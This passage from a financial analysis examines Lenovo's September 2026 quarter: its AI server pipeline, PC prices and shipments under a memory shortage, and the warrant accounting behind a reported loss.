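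From the March quarter to the June quarter, the infrastructure group's operating profit rose by about 20 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. In the following quarter, it rose by about 11 cents per extra dollar (both calculated). This slowdown is consistent with a gain that was largest in the June quarter. It would also make sense if cheaper memory was running out, or if GPU servers, where Lenovo passes on more of its costs, made up a larger share of sales. The published figures are not detailed enough to separate these two effects.

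Gorakhpurwalla told analysts that the 9.1% margin in the June quarter was not a one-time result. He credited reliable supply, simpler sales and Lenovo's cooling technology, advantages that could outlast a memory shortage. The margin rose again in the September quarter, which gives his claim some support. But memory was still scarce that quarter, so the result does not show how the business would do when buyers have more choice.

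Lenovo also wants to sell more storage, where margins are much higher. 李 reports that in November Cheng compared the group's 9.6% margin with about 15% at Dell's equivalent business in its latest quarter, and said the gap was mainly because Dell sells many times more storage. Yang put gross margins in storage at 60% to 70%. Lenovo has bought and just finished integrating Infinidat, an Israeli maker of storage systems for large companies. Infinidat had a record quarter, but when Gorakhpurwalla spoke to analysts in August, its higher margins were only about to enter the group's results, so they cannot explain the jump to 9.1% in the June quarter.

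## What the $80 billion server pipeline means

Lenovo put its AI server pipeline at $80 billion at the end of September 2026, about seven times what the whole infrastructure group sold in the quarter. A pipeline is a running total of the deals that a company's sales staff are working on. Those deals can be a long way from revenue. Suppose an AI cloud company wants 50 racks at $4 million each, a deal worth $200 million. It would go through these stages:

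1. **Enquiry.** The customer asks Lenovo, and probably some of its rivals, for a design and a price.
2. **Qualified prospect.** Lenovo's sales staff check that the customer has the money, a building with enough power, and someone with authority to sign.
3. **Signed order.** The customer commits to buy, often with a deposit.
4. **Backlog.** The $200 million is now a firm order that Lenovo has not yet delivered.
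5. **Delivery.** Lenovo ships the racks in batches as parts arrive.
6. **Recognised revenue.** Lenovo records a sale when control of a rack passes to the customer, usually on delivery or after a test. If 30 racks have reached that point by the end of the quarter, revenue is $120 million and $80 million stays in the backlog.

In the first two stages, the customer can withdraw at almost no cost. After signing, it may lose its deposit or owe a penalty.

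"Pipeline" has a less settled meaning than "backlog", and accounting rules don't define it. Some companies count every deal at full value. Others weight each deal by its chance of success, so a $200 million enquiry with a 30% chance adds $60 million.

### Lenovo's definition

Lenovo defined the pipeline most clearly on its August earnings call, when it stood at $54 billion. A JPMorgan analyst asked whether it covered only GPU business and confirmed orders, and how long delivery would take. Gorakhpurwalla replied that Lenovo does not forecast committed orders and instead talks about the pipeline as a guide to relative growth. It consists of customer engagements, deals and future orders that are "uncommitted or unqualified at that point". He said they turn into commitments at a fairly normal rate, which Lenovo does not publish.

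Gorakhpurwalla gave no delivery time and did not say whether Lenovo weights deals by probability. He also did not say whether all the equipment in the pipeline has GPUs. He attributed part of the pipeline's growth to customers replacing old servers and buying storage, so the total may include some equipment without them.

Many Chinese reports treat the same figure as firmer. 凤凰网 and 张 call the $80 billion *chubei dingdan*, or "reserved orders". 卜, in *从PC巨头到服务器玩家，联想AI转型迎来收获期*, went further in August and called the $54 billion "orders in hand". On that reading, Lenovo had already secured about a year and a half of server revenue.

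By contrast, 肖恩's *服务器订单大超预期后，联想会走上Oracle的老路吗？* (2026) treats the August figure as sales opportunities Lenovo still has to pursue. Futurum's *Lenovo Q1 FY 2027* also distinguishes the figure from fully committed orders.

The evidence favours the second reading. Gorakhpurwalla's definition supports it, and so does Lenovo's August filing, which describes the AI server pipeline as "spanning hyperscaler, AI Cloud and enterprise AI opportunities". The same filing uses "backlog" for projects that customers have booked with the services group, so Lenovo distinguishes between the two terms.

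Yang's comments in November suggest the definition had not changed by then. He said not all of the $80 billion would convert, 李 reports. According to 张, Yang also said more memory would let Lenovo deliver more servers and turn more potential demand into formal orders. If the whole $80 billion were already on order, more memory would speed up deliveries but not create orders.

Yang's remark also suggests why a serious customer might still be in the pipeline. Lenovo's memory agreements do not fix the price, so it risks a loss if it signs a fixed-price order before it has the memory. This gives Lenovo a reason to wait even when the customer is ready to buy.

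Lenovo has not published an AI server backlog, so it is unclear how much of the $80 billion is firm. Taken literally, Gorakhpurwalla's definition would exclude signed orders, and Lenovo would have a backlog on top of the pipeline. But sales teams often leave a deal in the pipeline until they deliver it.

### How fast it grew

The pipeline was $15.5 billion at the end of 2025, according to a Lenovo press release carried by SpaceDaily. It has grown more than fivefold since.

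| End of | AI server pipeline | Change on previous quarter | Infrastructure revenue in the quarter | Pipeline as a multiple of that revenue (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $15.5 billion | | $5.2 billion | 3.0 |
| March 2026 | $21 billion | 35% (calculated) | $5.6 billion | 3.7 |
| June 2026 | $54 billion | 157% | $8.5 billion | 6.4 |
| September 2026 | $80 billion | 48% (calculated) | $11.3 billion | 7.1 |

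李 gives the pipeline's latest increase as nearly 58%, but a rise from $54 billion to $80 billion is 48%. 刘 also puts the increase at almost half, measured in yuan.

GPU servers probably brought in only about $3 billion of the quarter's $11.3 billion. At that rate, Lenovo would take almost seven years to deliver $80 billion, rather than the nearly two years that the multiple of seven suggests. Even at the highest possible GPU server revenue, $6.4 billion, it would take about three years. (These times are calculations based on the earlier estimates.) Lenovo will therefore have to sell AI servers much faster than it does now, or a large part of the pipeline will never become revenue.

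The $21 billion pipeline in March allows a rough estimate of how much turned into sales over the next six months. Yang said AI was the smaller part of the infrastructure business in the June quarter, so GPU servers brought in less than $4.3 billion then. Adding the September maximum of $6.4 billion gives at most $10.7 billion, or about half of the March pipeline. If GPU servers brought in $3 billion in the September quarter and no more than that in the June quarter, the share was below 30%. It would be lower if some of those sales came from deals that entered the pipeline after March. The remaining March deals have not necessarily failed, since large projects often take longer than six months.

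Lenovo's factories are probably not the main obstacle. Lenovo's May slides put its annual capacity at more than 70,000 racks of all kinds, including more than 11,000 liquid-cooled racks for AI. At an illustrative $4 million each, $80 billion would buy 20,000 racks, which is less than two years' output at the liquid-cooled capacity. Lenovo has less control over the supply of GPUs and memory. In August, Cheng said that AI server demand could outgrow the supplies Lenovo had arranged based on earlier forecasts (刘, 2026, *AI服务器订单火爆*).

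### Why it is not a forecast

Shortages make pipelines less reliable. A cloud company that needs 100 racks and fears a long wait may ask Lenovo, Dell and Supermicro for 100 each. Their combined pipelines then show 300 racks, and 200 disappear when the customer signs with one supplier. Firm orders can also contain duplicates, but deposits and penalties make these expensive, while an enquiry is free.

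An unnamed person at a company in the industry told 刘 that some customers had bought early because they feared higher prices and shortages, and that fear of missing out explained more of their budget growth than clear business plans did. This is one person's account of the market in general, so it doesn't show how much of Lenovo's pipeline is inflated. But it does weaken Yang's argument that the pipeline's growth is meaningful even if some deals fail. That argument works if the share of deals that fail stays about the same, but double ordering would raise that share just when the pipeline was growing fastest.

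Higher prices can also make the pipeline grow without any new demand. If Lenovo had raised its quotes by 10% across the June pipeline, the total would have risen by $5.4 billion with no extra servers. Lenovo reports the pipeline only in dollars, so outsiders cannot separate price from volume.

If all $80 billion became revenue over two years, it would bring in $10 billion a quarter, more than three times the estimated current rate for GPU servers. If only 25% did, it would bring in $2.5 billion a quarter, slightly less than Lenovo probably sells now, and any growth would have to come from new deals. What Lenovo has published is consistent with both outcomes.

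Even a signed order can be delayed if the customer's building isn't ready or the local grid can't supply the power. A customer may also wait for the next generation of GPUs, and Lenovo scheduled its first Rubin systems for the second half of 2026 in its May slides.

### The customers and their money

Lenovo groups the opportunities by customer type (hyperscalers, AI cloud companies and enterprises), but its August filing does not give each group's share. Lenovo attributes the pipeline's growth to AI cloud companies and to enterprises adopting AI agents. Gorakhpurwalla said on the August call that most of the pipeline came from enterprises' use of agents. So far, though, sales have grown fastest in the AI cloud business. That may be compatible with Gorakhpurwalla's account, because enterprises also run agents on computers they rent from cloud companies.

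Lenovo has many AI customers, and its May slides list more than 5,800 AI deployments, but a few dozen deals could be worth more than all the others. Cheng said in August that some of the AI server projects under negotiation could be worth $500 million to $1 billion or more each, according to 刘. At that size, 26 to 52 deals would account for the entire $26 billion increase between June and September. One $1 billion delivery would equal about a third of the estimated GPU server revenue for a quarter, so moving it by a few weeks could noticeably change Lenovo's results.

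The newer AI cloud companies are a particular concern because many depend on borrowed money. Such a company typically signs a contract to rent computing power to an AI developer or another large user, known as the off-taker, then borrows against the expected rent to buy the servers. If interest rates rise or lenders begin to doubt the off-taker, the cloud company may be unable to complete its purchase even though it still wants the servers. One of the main questions in 财新网's *联想单季营收首超2000亿元 AI泡沫担忧下AI服务器实现三倍增长* (2026) was how Lenovo controls this risk.

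李 reports that Cheng described three ways of selling to these customers. Some pay in advance. Others pay when the equipment arrives, and Lenovo transfers ownership of the GPUs only after it has been paid. In the third arrangement, an outside financial institution funds the purchase. Cheng also said insurance covers almost all of what customers owe Lenovo.

These arrangements should limit Lenovo's losses if a customer fails to pay, but they do much less to make the pipeline reliable. Insurance on unpaid bills covers equipment that Lenovo has already sold, not deals that customers abandon before signing. The third arrangement also depends on a lender agreeing to fund the purchase.

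Yang agrees it is reasonable to ask whether the computing shortage has produced too many new cloud companies, and he expects some to fail, according to 刘. He also said that, judging by customer feedback, the off-takers for Lenovo's cloud equipment had no idle servers. That is encouraging evidence of current demand, though it comes from the seller. It is weaker evidence about deals in the pipeline, whose servers may not start running for a year or more.

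Signed contracts carry risks too. 肖恩 compares Lenovo with Oracle, whose contracted but undelivered business jumped from $138 billion to $455 billion in one quarter, helped by an enormous order from OpenAI. Those signed contracts were firmer than Lenovo's pipeline, but Oracle's shares still lost more than half their value from their peak as investors worried about how much the company would have to spend to fulfil them. Lenovo needs far less capital for each dollar of future revenue because it sells its servers instead of building data centres to rent out.

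### Dell and Supermicro

Lenovo's two larger rivals among branded server makers publish their firm orders, which are more informative than Lenovo's pipeline figure. The amounts below come from 刘's August article and Lenovo's statements. The rivals' quarters ended several months before Lenovo's.

| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Firm orders received in the quarter | Pipeline at the end of the quarter |
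|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | To 1 May 2026 | $16.1 billion from AI servers | $24.4 billion for AI servers | |
| Supermicro | April–June 2026 | $11.1 billion, whole company | More than $60 billion | |
| Lenovo | July–September 2026 | About $3 billion from GPU servers (estimated) | Not published | $80 billion |

Dell's AI server orders exceeded its AI server revenue by $8.3 billion, so its backlog must have grown by about that much, assuming no cancellations. It also forecast AI server revenue of about $60 billion for its financial year ending in early 2027. Dell sold roughly five times as much AI equipment in one quarter as Lenovo probably did in the September quarter.

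Supermicro's orders exceeded its revenue by about $49 billion. If no orders were cancelled, its backlog at the end of June was at least that large, and the company expected to deliver the new orders over several quarters. Lenovo's pipeline on the same date was $54 billion, but customers had not committed to those deals. Ranking the companies by these two figures would make Lenovo look bigger in AI servers, even though Supermicro's business was far more certain.

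Some orders may also not be firm. 刘 notes that several companies with very large orders have warned that part of the demand still depends on the customer's final confirmation. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a much smaller competitor in this market, also reports an AI backlog, which was only a few billion dollars in 2025.

Dell's experience is also a guide to how much Lenovo might earn. According to 肖恩, Dell's profit margin on AI servers is in the mid-single digits, and its overall gross margin fell as AI servers became a larger part of its sales. If Lenovo delivered the entire $80 billion at a 5% margin, it would make $4 billion. The infrastructure group would earn slightly more than that in one year at its September-quarter rate of profit, probably mostly from equipment outside the AI pipeline.

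## PCs, phones and the memory shortage

Lenovo shipped 22.4% fewer PCs in the September quarter than a year earlier, but revenue from its devices group rose 15% because higher prices made up for the drop in sales. PC prices had risen mainly because of the price of memory, which had gone up largely because AI data centres were buying so much of it.

### How AI data centres raised the price of a laptop

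An AI server uses two kinds of memory. Its GPUs need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the GPU and supplies it with data very quickly. Its ordinary processors need large amounts of conventional DRAM. A server with 512 gigabytes of conventional DRAM has as much as 32 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. They can divide much of their factory capacity between HBM, server memory and the memory in PCs and phones, so when AI companies offered higher prices, they moved production towards HBM and server memory. HBM makes the shortage worse because each gigabyte takes roughly three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. A new factory takes years to build, so supply can't catch up quickly.

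PC and phone makers compete for the remaining memory and pass the higher cost on to their customers. The effect is largest on cheap machines. If memory adds $100 to the price of every laptop, a $400 model becomes 25% more expensive but a $1,600 model only about 6%. Some people who would have bought the cheap one keep their old laptop for another year. Others buy a better model because the relative difference in price is now smaller.

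Lenovo was already reporting industry-wide component shortages and rising costs in its results for October to December 2025. By the following autumn, retail prices fully reflected the higher costs, according to Ishan Dutt, a research director at the market research firm Omdia. Dutt also said, in 金融界's *Omdia：三季度全球PC出货量下滑21%* (2026), that retailers were selling fewer PCs and that average prices had risen by double digits.

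### The PC market in the September quarter

Research firms broadly agree on how far the PC market fell. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 62.7 million PCs shipped worldwide, down 20.1% from a year earlier. Omdia (2026) counted 58.1 million, down 21.2%. Gartner's figures, reported in Free Press Journal's *Global PC Shipments Fall 22.4% To 55.4 Million In Q3 2026* (2026), show the steepest fall. The totals differ by several million because each firm uses its own definitions and estimates, so it is safest to compare a company's sales with the market total from the same research firm.

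These firms count a PC when its maker ships it, usually to a distributor or retailer, not when a customer buys it. The difference matters in 2026 because distributors and retailers stocked up early in the year, before prices rose. A shop that sells 100 laptops a month normally orders 300 a quarter. If it orders 400 in the spring and 200 in the summer, shipments to it fall by half, even though its customers bought the same number in both quarters.

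IDC considers this early buying a main reason for the weak September quarter, when shipments fell 9.1% from the June quarter instead of rising as they usually do. Early buying can't explain the whole decline, though, because shipments in the June quarter were themselves 3.8% lower than a year earlier, even with the extra stocking. Combining the two quarters removes the effect of orders that moved from one to the other, and the total is still about 12% below the same six months of 2025. (This total is calculated from IDC's figures and slightly overstates the fall in demand, because some of the stocking took place before April.) IDC forecasts a fall of 11.3% for the whole of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026). Roughly half of the September quarter's year-on-year decline was therefore probably due to the timing of orders.

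Some of the rest would have happened without a memory shortage. Companies and households had been replacing PCs to move from Windows 10 to Windows 11, and Fryba notes that these upgrades have ended. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10 in October 2025, so the September 2026 quarter is being compared with an unusually strong one a year earlier.

Forecasters expect the next quarter to be worse. Omdia predicts a 24% fall for October to December and another 7% fall for 2027, according to 第一财经's *机构：随着提前采购需求减弱，2026年第三季度全球PC出货量下滑21%* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (Kang, 2026) forecasts a 27% fall for the same quarter. If early buying were the main problem, sales should recover in 2027 once shops had cleared their stock, so Omdia's forecast of another fall that year suggests that it expects high prices to keep buyers away for longer.

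### Fewer PCs at higher prices

Other estimates support the 22.4% decline in Lenovo's shipments, which happens to match Gartner's figure for the whole market and could look like a mix-up. IDC estimates that Lenovo's shipments fell 22.6%, from 19.3 million to 14.9 million, according to IT之家's *IDC报告2026Q3全球PC出货量* (2026). EconoTimes gives a decline of 23%, to 15 million.

Lenovo described the increase in its average PC price only as double-digit, but its other figures show that it must have been large. If shipments fall 22.4%, Lenovo sells 77.6 PCs for every 100 it sold a year earlier. For revenue just to stay level, the average price has to rise 29%. If revenue grows 10%, the price increase is

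1.10 ÷ 0.776 ≈ 1.42, or 42%.

Lenovo's actual PC revenue growth was probably close to that 10%. 凤凰网 reports that both parts of the devices group, "PCs and smart devices" and phones, grew by at least 10%. The group as a whole grew 14.9%. Assuming that phones make up no more than a fifth of its revenue, PCs and smart devices can have grown by at most about 16%. But that business also includes tablets, whose revenue rose 65%. If tablets brought in 5% of its revenue a year earlier, PCs alone grew between about 7% and 13%, and the average PC price rose between 38% and 46%. (These are calculations. They measure revenue per PC, which includes accessories and other extras.)

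An average can rise that much without any one laptop becoming 40% more expensive, because it also rises when customers choose better models. Lenovo's premium PCs made up 63% of its shipments, 13.5 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to 张. Combined with the fall in total shipments, these percentages show where Lenovo lost its sales:

| Lenovo PCs | Share of shipments, September quarter 2025 | Share, September quarter 2026 | Change in number shipped (calculated) |
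|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 49.5% | 63% | –1% |
| All others | 50.5% | 37% | –43% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | –22.4% |

Nearly the whole decline was in cheaper PCs. But if Lenovo defines "premium" by price, a laptop that went from $750 to $850 could have become premium with no change to the machine itself, and the company may have sold fewer of its better machines too.

The shift to premium models explains only a small part of the higher average price. The shift alone would have raised the average by about 9% if a premium PC costs twice as much as the others, or about 14% if it costs three times as much. Most of the increase must have come from similar machines becoming more expensive, probably by 20% to 35%. If memory and storage made up 15% of a PC's price a year earlier, their cost would have had to triple to raise the price by 30% on their own.

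Business customers seem to have accepted the price increases more readily than consumers. Lenovo's revenue from commercial PCs grew nearly 20%, 凤凰网 reports. Since total PC revenue probably grew 13% at most, consumer PC revenue must have grown much more slowly and may have fallen. A company that replaces its laptops every four years has often already budgeted for them, while a family can put off the purchase.

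Prices also kept rising during 2026. Lenovo had 24.2% of the PC market in the June quarter, according to Outsourcing Today's *Lenovo delivers strongest quarter in Group history*, a copy of the company's press release. That is about 16.7 million PCs, based on IDC's total. Shipments therefore fell about 11% between the June and September quarters, but devices revenue rose slightly, from $17.1 billion to $17.4 billion. If PC revenue grew at the same rate as devices revenue, the average PC price rose about 14% in three months.

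Higher prices help Lenovo's growth figures only for a while, because from early 2027 the comparison will be with early 2026, when prices already included part of the increase. If shipments are still falling by then, PC revenue is likely to fall too unless prices rise further. IDC expects prices to stay well above their 2025 level but thinks overstocked shops may offer discounts.

### A smaller share and a bigger lead

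Lenovo's share of the PC market was 23.8% in the September quarter. Fryba writes that the company had expanded its share to that level, but it was lower than a year earlier. In November 2025 Lenovo reported a record 25.6%, and in the following quarter it still had 25.2%. What grew was its lead over HP, which Lenovo puts at a record 7.2 percentage points. The figures that IT之家 reproduces from IDC show how both can be true:

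| PC maker | Shipments, September quarter 2025 | Shipments, September quarter 2026 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 19.3 million | 14.9 million | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| HP | 15.0 million | 10.3 million | 19.1% | 16.5% |
| Dell | 10.1 million | 7.6 million | 12.9% | 12.1% |
| Apple | 6.7 million | 5.9 million | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| ASUS | 6.0 million | 5.5 million | 7.6% | 8.7% |
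| Others | 21.7 million | 18.5 million | 27.6% | 29.5% |

Lenovo lost 0.8 percentage points of market share and HP lost 2.6, so the gap between them widened from 5.5 points to more than seven. Apple, ASUS and the smaller makers gained the share that the top three lost. If Lenovo had kept its share from a year earlier, it would have shipped about 15.4 million PCs, half a million more than it did.

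IDC now puts Lenovo's share for the September quarter of 2025 at 24.6%, one point below the record that Lenovo reported at the time, probably because IDC has since raised its estimate of the whole market. Lenovo's share fell 0.8 points in a year on the revised figure and 1.8 points on the original. The revised figure is the better comparison because it comes from the same data as the 2026 share. EconoTimes gives Lenovo 26.3% for the latest quarter, but this isn't comparable with the earlier record because it is a share of a smaller market total of 57 million. The same article reports that Lenovo's shipments fell faster than the market, so Lenovo's share also fell on EconoTimes's figures.

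Lenovo's lead widened entirely because HP lost ground, so it is weak evidence that Lenovo's PC business has become stronger. In its results for the last three months of 2025, Lenovo could still say that its PC shipments had beaten the market for ten quarters in a row. That streak had ended by the September quarter of 2026.

Losing share of shipments may still have been a sensible choice. When memory is scarce, a maker can earn more by putting it into expensive laptops and leaving the cheapest sales to rivals. Lenovo's steady premium shipments fit that explanation, but they would also fit if Lenovo had wanted to sell more cheap laptops and either lacked the memory or found that customers wouldn't pay the price.

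### Phones

The cheapest phones have the same memory problem as the cheapest laptops. Revenue from Lenovo's Motorola phones still grew by at least 10% in the September quarter, which 凤凰网 attributes to a better mix of models and to price management. A year earlier, Lenovo had reported record phone volumes. The change of emphasis suggests that Motorola's recent growth, like Lenovo's PC growth, came more from price than from the number of units sold.

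### Why the devices margin held up

The devices group made an operating profit of $1,226 million on revenue of $17.4 billion, a margin of 7.1%, the same as in the June quarter. But the soaring cost of memory is squeezing Lenovo's margins, according to the Bloomberg report that Dina cites.

Lenovo's devices margin probably fell slightly from a year earlier, although Fryba describes it as unchanged. In the September quarter of 2025, infrastructure and services together earned about $540 million, roughly a third of the three groups' combined profit. The devices group therefore earned about $1.1 billion, or between 7.2% and 7.5% of its revenue (calculated from rounded figures). On this estimate, its profit grew about 10% over the following year, while its revenue grew 15%.

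Lenovo had to raise prices by more than its costs rose just to keep its margin nearly level. Suppose a laptop sells for $700 with a profit of $50, or 7.1%, and memory then adds $200 to its cost. As with GPU servers, passing on only the extra cost would lower the margin, in this case to 5.6%. Lenovo would have to charge about $915 to restore the 7.1% margin.

Lenovo therefore makes more profit on each PC, so its total profit can grow while shipments fall. If the group's 7% margin also applies to PCs, the profit on an average PC rose by roughly 40%, as its price did.

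Bloomberg's account could also be consistent with the steady operating margin if it refers to gross margin. Higher memory prices reduce gross margin directly, while operating margin also depends on salaries, marketing and research, which don't rise just because memory does. If these other costs were $1.2 billion in both quarters, they would have fallen from 7.9% of devices revenue to 6.9%, and the devices group's gross margin could have dropped one percentage point without changing its operating margin. Gross margin for the whole company rose over the year, but Lenovo attributed the rise in the June quarter mainly to infrastructure, so gross margin in devices may still have fallen.

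Memory that Lenovo bought before prices rose may also have helped, as it probably did with servers. The margin has held at 7.1% for two quarters, which is encouraging but not long enough to show that Lenovo can pass every cost increase on to customers.

### Competing with its own servers for memory

The same shortage limits Lenovo's server business. Yang said in November that the supply of memory, chips and other key parts, not demand, was holding back deliveries, according to 张. A server can't ship without its memory, so one missing component can delay a sale worth many times the component's price.

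Yang has an interest in this explanation, since it suggests that Lenovo will sell the undelivered servers later. But IDC also found that limited supply was holding back PC makers, and memory makers sell to both markets, so the shortage probably affected servers too.

Lenovo's main protection against the memory shortage is its supply agreements, which fix the quantity of memory but not the price. Its stock of parts and its own factories also help. Memory companies want to keep Lenovo as a customer because it is the largest PC maker and one of the largest server makers. These advantages do more to keep its factories running than to hold down costs, so Lenovo still depends on customers accepting higher prices.

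Devices and servers can also compete for memory. Their memory modules differ, but manufacturers make them from similar chips on the same production lines, so Lenovo could ask a supplier for more server memory and less laptop memory. The infrastructure group's operating margin is now 2.5 percentage points higher than the devices group's, which gives Lenovo a reason to favor servers. If it shifted too much memory to them, it would lose more of the PC market, and the business customers who buy its laptops are often the ones it hopes to sell servers to.

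## Why record sales came with a $640 million loss

Lenovo's three groups all made an operating profit in the September quarter: $1,226 million from devices, $1,091 million from infrastructure and $801 million from services, a total of $3,118 million. The company still reported a $640 million loss attributable to shareholders, mainly because a rise in its share price required it to record a $1,906 million charge. The group profits come from 凤凰网 and the company totals from 联想控股's notice.

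| September quarter 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Combined operating profit of the three groups | 3,118 |
| Head-office costs, eliminations and other differences (calculated) | –1,182 |
| Operating profit before warrants and other non-cash items | 1,936 |
| Loss on warrants | –1,906 |
| Other non-cash items | –147 |
| **Operating loss** | **–117** |
| Interest and other non-operating items | –276 |
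| **Loss before tax** | **–393** |
| Tax | –320 |
| Loss for the period | –713 |
| Part of the loss borne by minority interests | 73 |
| **Loss for Lenovo's shareholders** | **–640** |

The $1,182 million consists mostly of head-office costs and profits the groups made by selling to one another. Lenovo gave a breakdown for the June quarter in its August filing: $602 million of internal profits, $712 million of head-office costs, and $94 million of depreciation and amortisation not assigned to any group. Head-office costs had risen from $414 million a year earlier, partly because of currency losses, provisions for claims and a larger staff.

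Those three items add up to $1,408 million, but the gap between group profits and the company's operating profit that quarter was $1,161 million. Most of the difference is interest. Lenovo deducts finance costs from the groups' profits but not from the company's operating profit, so the reconciliation adds them back and deducts them again further down. The infrastructure group's 9.1% margin in the June quarter was therefore already net of $105 million in finance costs. The cost of financing parts for server customers reduces the group's published margin, even though interest is normally deducted after operating profit.

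The gap barely grew between the June and September quarters, while the groups' combined profit rose by $434 million. Nearly all of that increase therefore reached the company's operating profit before warrants, which was more than two and a half times the $756 million of a year earlier. The warrant charge removed all but $30 million of that profit, and other non-cash items turned the remainder into a loss. It was Lenovo's first operating loss since 2017, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina cites. Lenovo narrowly avoided one in the June quarter, when investment gains of $250 million left it with an operating profit of $19 million.

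### Tax and minority interests

Lenovo recorded $320 million of tax on a pre-tax loss of $393 million, nearly three times as much tax as a year earlier. 凤凰网 notes that the company did not explain this. The most likely reason is that the warrant charge doesn't reduce Lenovo's taxable profit. In the June quarter's accounts, the warrant loss is $1,690 million both before and after tax, so it brought no tax relief. Likewise, a year earlier, Lenovo recorded no tax on a $152 million gain on the warrants.

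Without the warrant charge, Lenovo would have made a pre-tax profit of $1,513 million. The $320 million of tax is 21% of that, compared with 20% in the June quarter and 18% in the September quarter of 2025, calculated the same way. Those rates are ordinary for a company that pays 16.5% in Hong Kong and different rates elsewhere. Tax authorities also generally assess companies country by country, so a subsidiary that sells servers at a profit in the United States owes American tax even if its Hong Kong parent made a loss.

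Minority interests are the outside owners of businesses that Lenovo controls but doesn't fully own. Fujitsu, for example, owns 49% of a PC company it runs jointly with Lenovo. These owners bore $73 million of the September quarter's loss, after receiving a $131 million profit in the June quarter.

Investments probably explain the reversal. About $118 million of the minority shareholders' June-quarter profit was their share of gains on Lenovo's stakes in other companies. In the September quarter, Lenovo's other non-cash items went from a gain of $186 million to a loss of $147 million, which would be consistent with a fall in the value of some of those stakes.

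### How the warrants work

Lenovo issued 1.15 billion warrants on 8 January 2025 at HK$1.43 each, for a total of HK$1,645 million (about $212 million). Each warrant lets its holder buy one Lenovo share at a set price until 8 January 2028, a date that can move back by three months. The price was originally HK$12.31 but has fallen to HK$11.51 under the adjustment terms. Holders can exercise or transfer only a limited number of warrants in each 12-month period.

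Suppose an investor bought 1,000 warrants for HK$1,430 and exercises them when the shares trade at HK$16.35. Lenovo can settle in either of two ways:

- It can issue 1,000 new shares, worth HK$16,350, and receive HK$11,510 for them.
- It can pay the investor the difference, HK$4,840, in cash.

The investor gains HK$4,840 either way, or HK$3,410 after the original cost.

Lenovo's accounts treat the warrants as a debt because they could be settled in cash. Under Hong Kong's accounting rules, a company can generally count a right to buy its shares as shareholders' equity only if it will exchange a fixed number of shares for a fixed amount of money. It then records the right once and never revalues it. Lenovo's warrants don't meet that test, so the company has to estimate their market value at the end of each quarter. It records any increase as a loss and any decrease as a gain.

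| Date | Value of the warrant liability |
|---|---|
| 8 January 2025 (price received) | $212 million |
| 31 March 2025 | $330 million |
| 31 March 2026 | $97 million |
| 30 June 2026 | $1,787 million |
| 30 September 2026 | about $3,690 million (calculated) |

The last figure is the June liability plus the September quarter's loss, assuming nobody exercised any warrants in between. In six months the warrants grew from a minor item to a liability more than half the size of the equity belonging to Lenovo's shareholders, which was $6.4 billion at the end of September.

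### What happens if the share price stays lower

Most of a warrant's value usually comes from what its holder would gain by exercising it immediately. For all 1.15 billion warrants, in US dollars, this exercise value is

1.15 billion × (share price − 11.51) ÷ 7.8

where 7.8 is the approximate number of Hong Kong dollars to one US dollar. If the share price is below HK$11.51, the exercise value is zero.

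| Lenovo share price | Exercise value of all the warrants (calculated) |
|---|---|
| HK$11.51 or less | nothing |
| HK$16.35 (close on 20 November 2026) | $0.7 billion |
| HK$25.00 | $2.0 billion |
| HK$37.58 (record close on 18 September 2026) | $3.8 billion |

A liability of $3,690 million corresponds to a share price of about HK$36.50, so Lenovo valued the warrants when its shares were close to September's record. By the time it published the results, the shares had lost more than half their value. Every HK$1 fall in the share price reduces the exercise value by about $147 million. If the shares were at HK$16.35 on 31 December, the exercise value would be about $3 billion lower than the September liability, and most of that difference would appear as a gain in Lenovo's next results.

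The gain would be somewhat smaller than $3 billion because warrants also have time value, the extra amount that a buyer would pay for the chance of a higher share price before the warrants expire. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard method for pricing such rights, gives a rough idea of its size. With a year left, interest rates of 3% and annual share price volatility of between 40% and 80%, the warrants would be worth between $0.8 billion and $1.1 billion. Lenovo's gain for the quarter would then be between $2.6 billion and $2.9 billion. (These are illustrative calculations, and Lenovo may value the warrants differently.)

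Such a gain would probably exceed the three groups' combined operating profit for the September quarter after head-office costs. Lenovo could then report its highest profit ever for a quarter in which its shares collapsed. ifeng.com (凤凰网) also says a gain is possible next quarter.

The gains and losses largely cancel out over the life of the warrants. Lenovo's total loss equals the value that holders receive at the end minus the $212 million they paid. If everyone exercised at HK$16.35, that loss would be about $0.5 billion over three years, even though Lenovo recorded $3.6 billion of losses in the half-year to September.

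The accounting also lowers Lenovo's reported profit when its shareholders get richer. A HK$1 rise in the share price adds about $1.6 billion to the market value of Lenovo's 12.4 billion existing shares and about $0.15 billion to the warrant liability. Shareholders are better off overall, but about 9% of their gain goes to the warrant holders, and only that 9% appears in Lenovo's income statement.

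The price on 30 September was public seven weeks before the results, so analysts could have estimated most of the charge. Their average forecast of a $38 million loss suggests some expected a smaller charge or had not updated their figures. The $602 million gap between that forecast and the actual loss is poor evidence that Lenovo's business did worse than expected.

Lenovo expects the revaluations to continue until the end of its 2027/28 financial year. Until then, its reported profit will depend heavily on the share price on the last day of each quarter.

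### Who holds them

The note on the warrants in Lenovo's August filing does not name the holders. 刘 reports that Lenovo issued them to Sureinvest Holdings, which Yang Yuanqing owns outright, to investment vehicles belonging to some of its managers, and to other professional investors. 凤凰网 gives the same list, but from the same original report, so it is not independent confirmation.

*Lenovo เผยรายได้ Q2 โต 48%* (2026), a report by the Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์, instead describes the warrants, along with the convertible bonds, as part of Lenovo's partnership with Alat, a manufacturing and technology company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

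Both accounts could be right. In 2024, Alat agreed to invest $2 billion in Lenovo through a convertible bond, and Lenovo agreed to set up a regional headquarters and a factory in Saudi Arabia. Lenovo issued the bond on 8 January 2025, the same day as the warrants, so it would be natural to describe them as one transaction. But the Thai report does not say that Alat bought any warrants, while 刘 names particular buyers. The August filing also refers to a single holder of the bond but several holders of the warrants. Most likely, Alat has the bond, and Yang, other managers and outside investors have the warrants.

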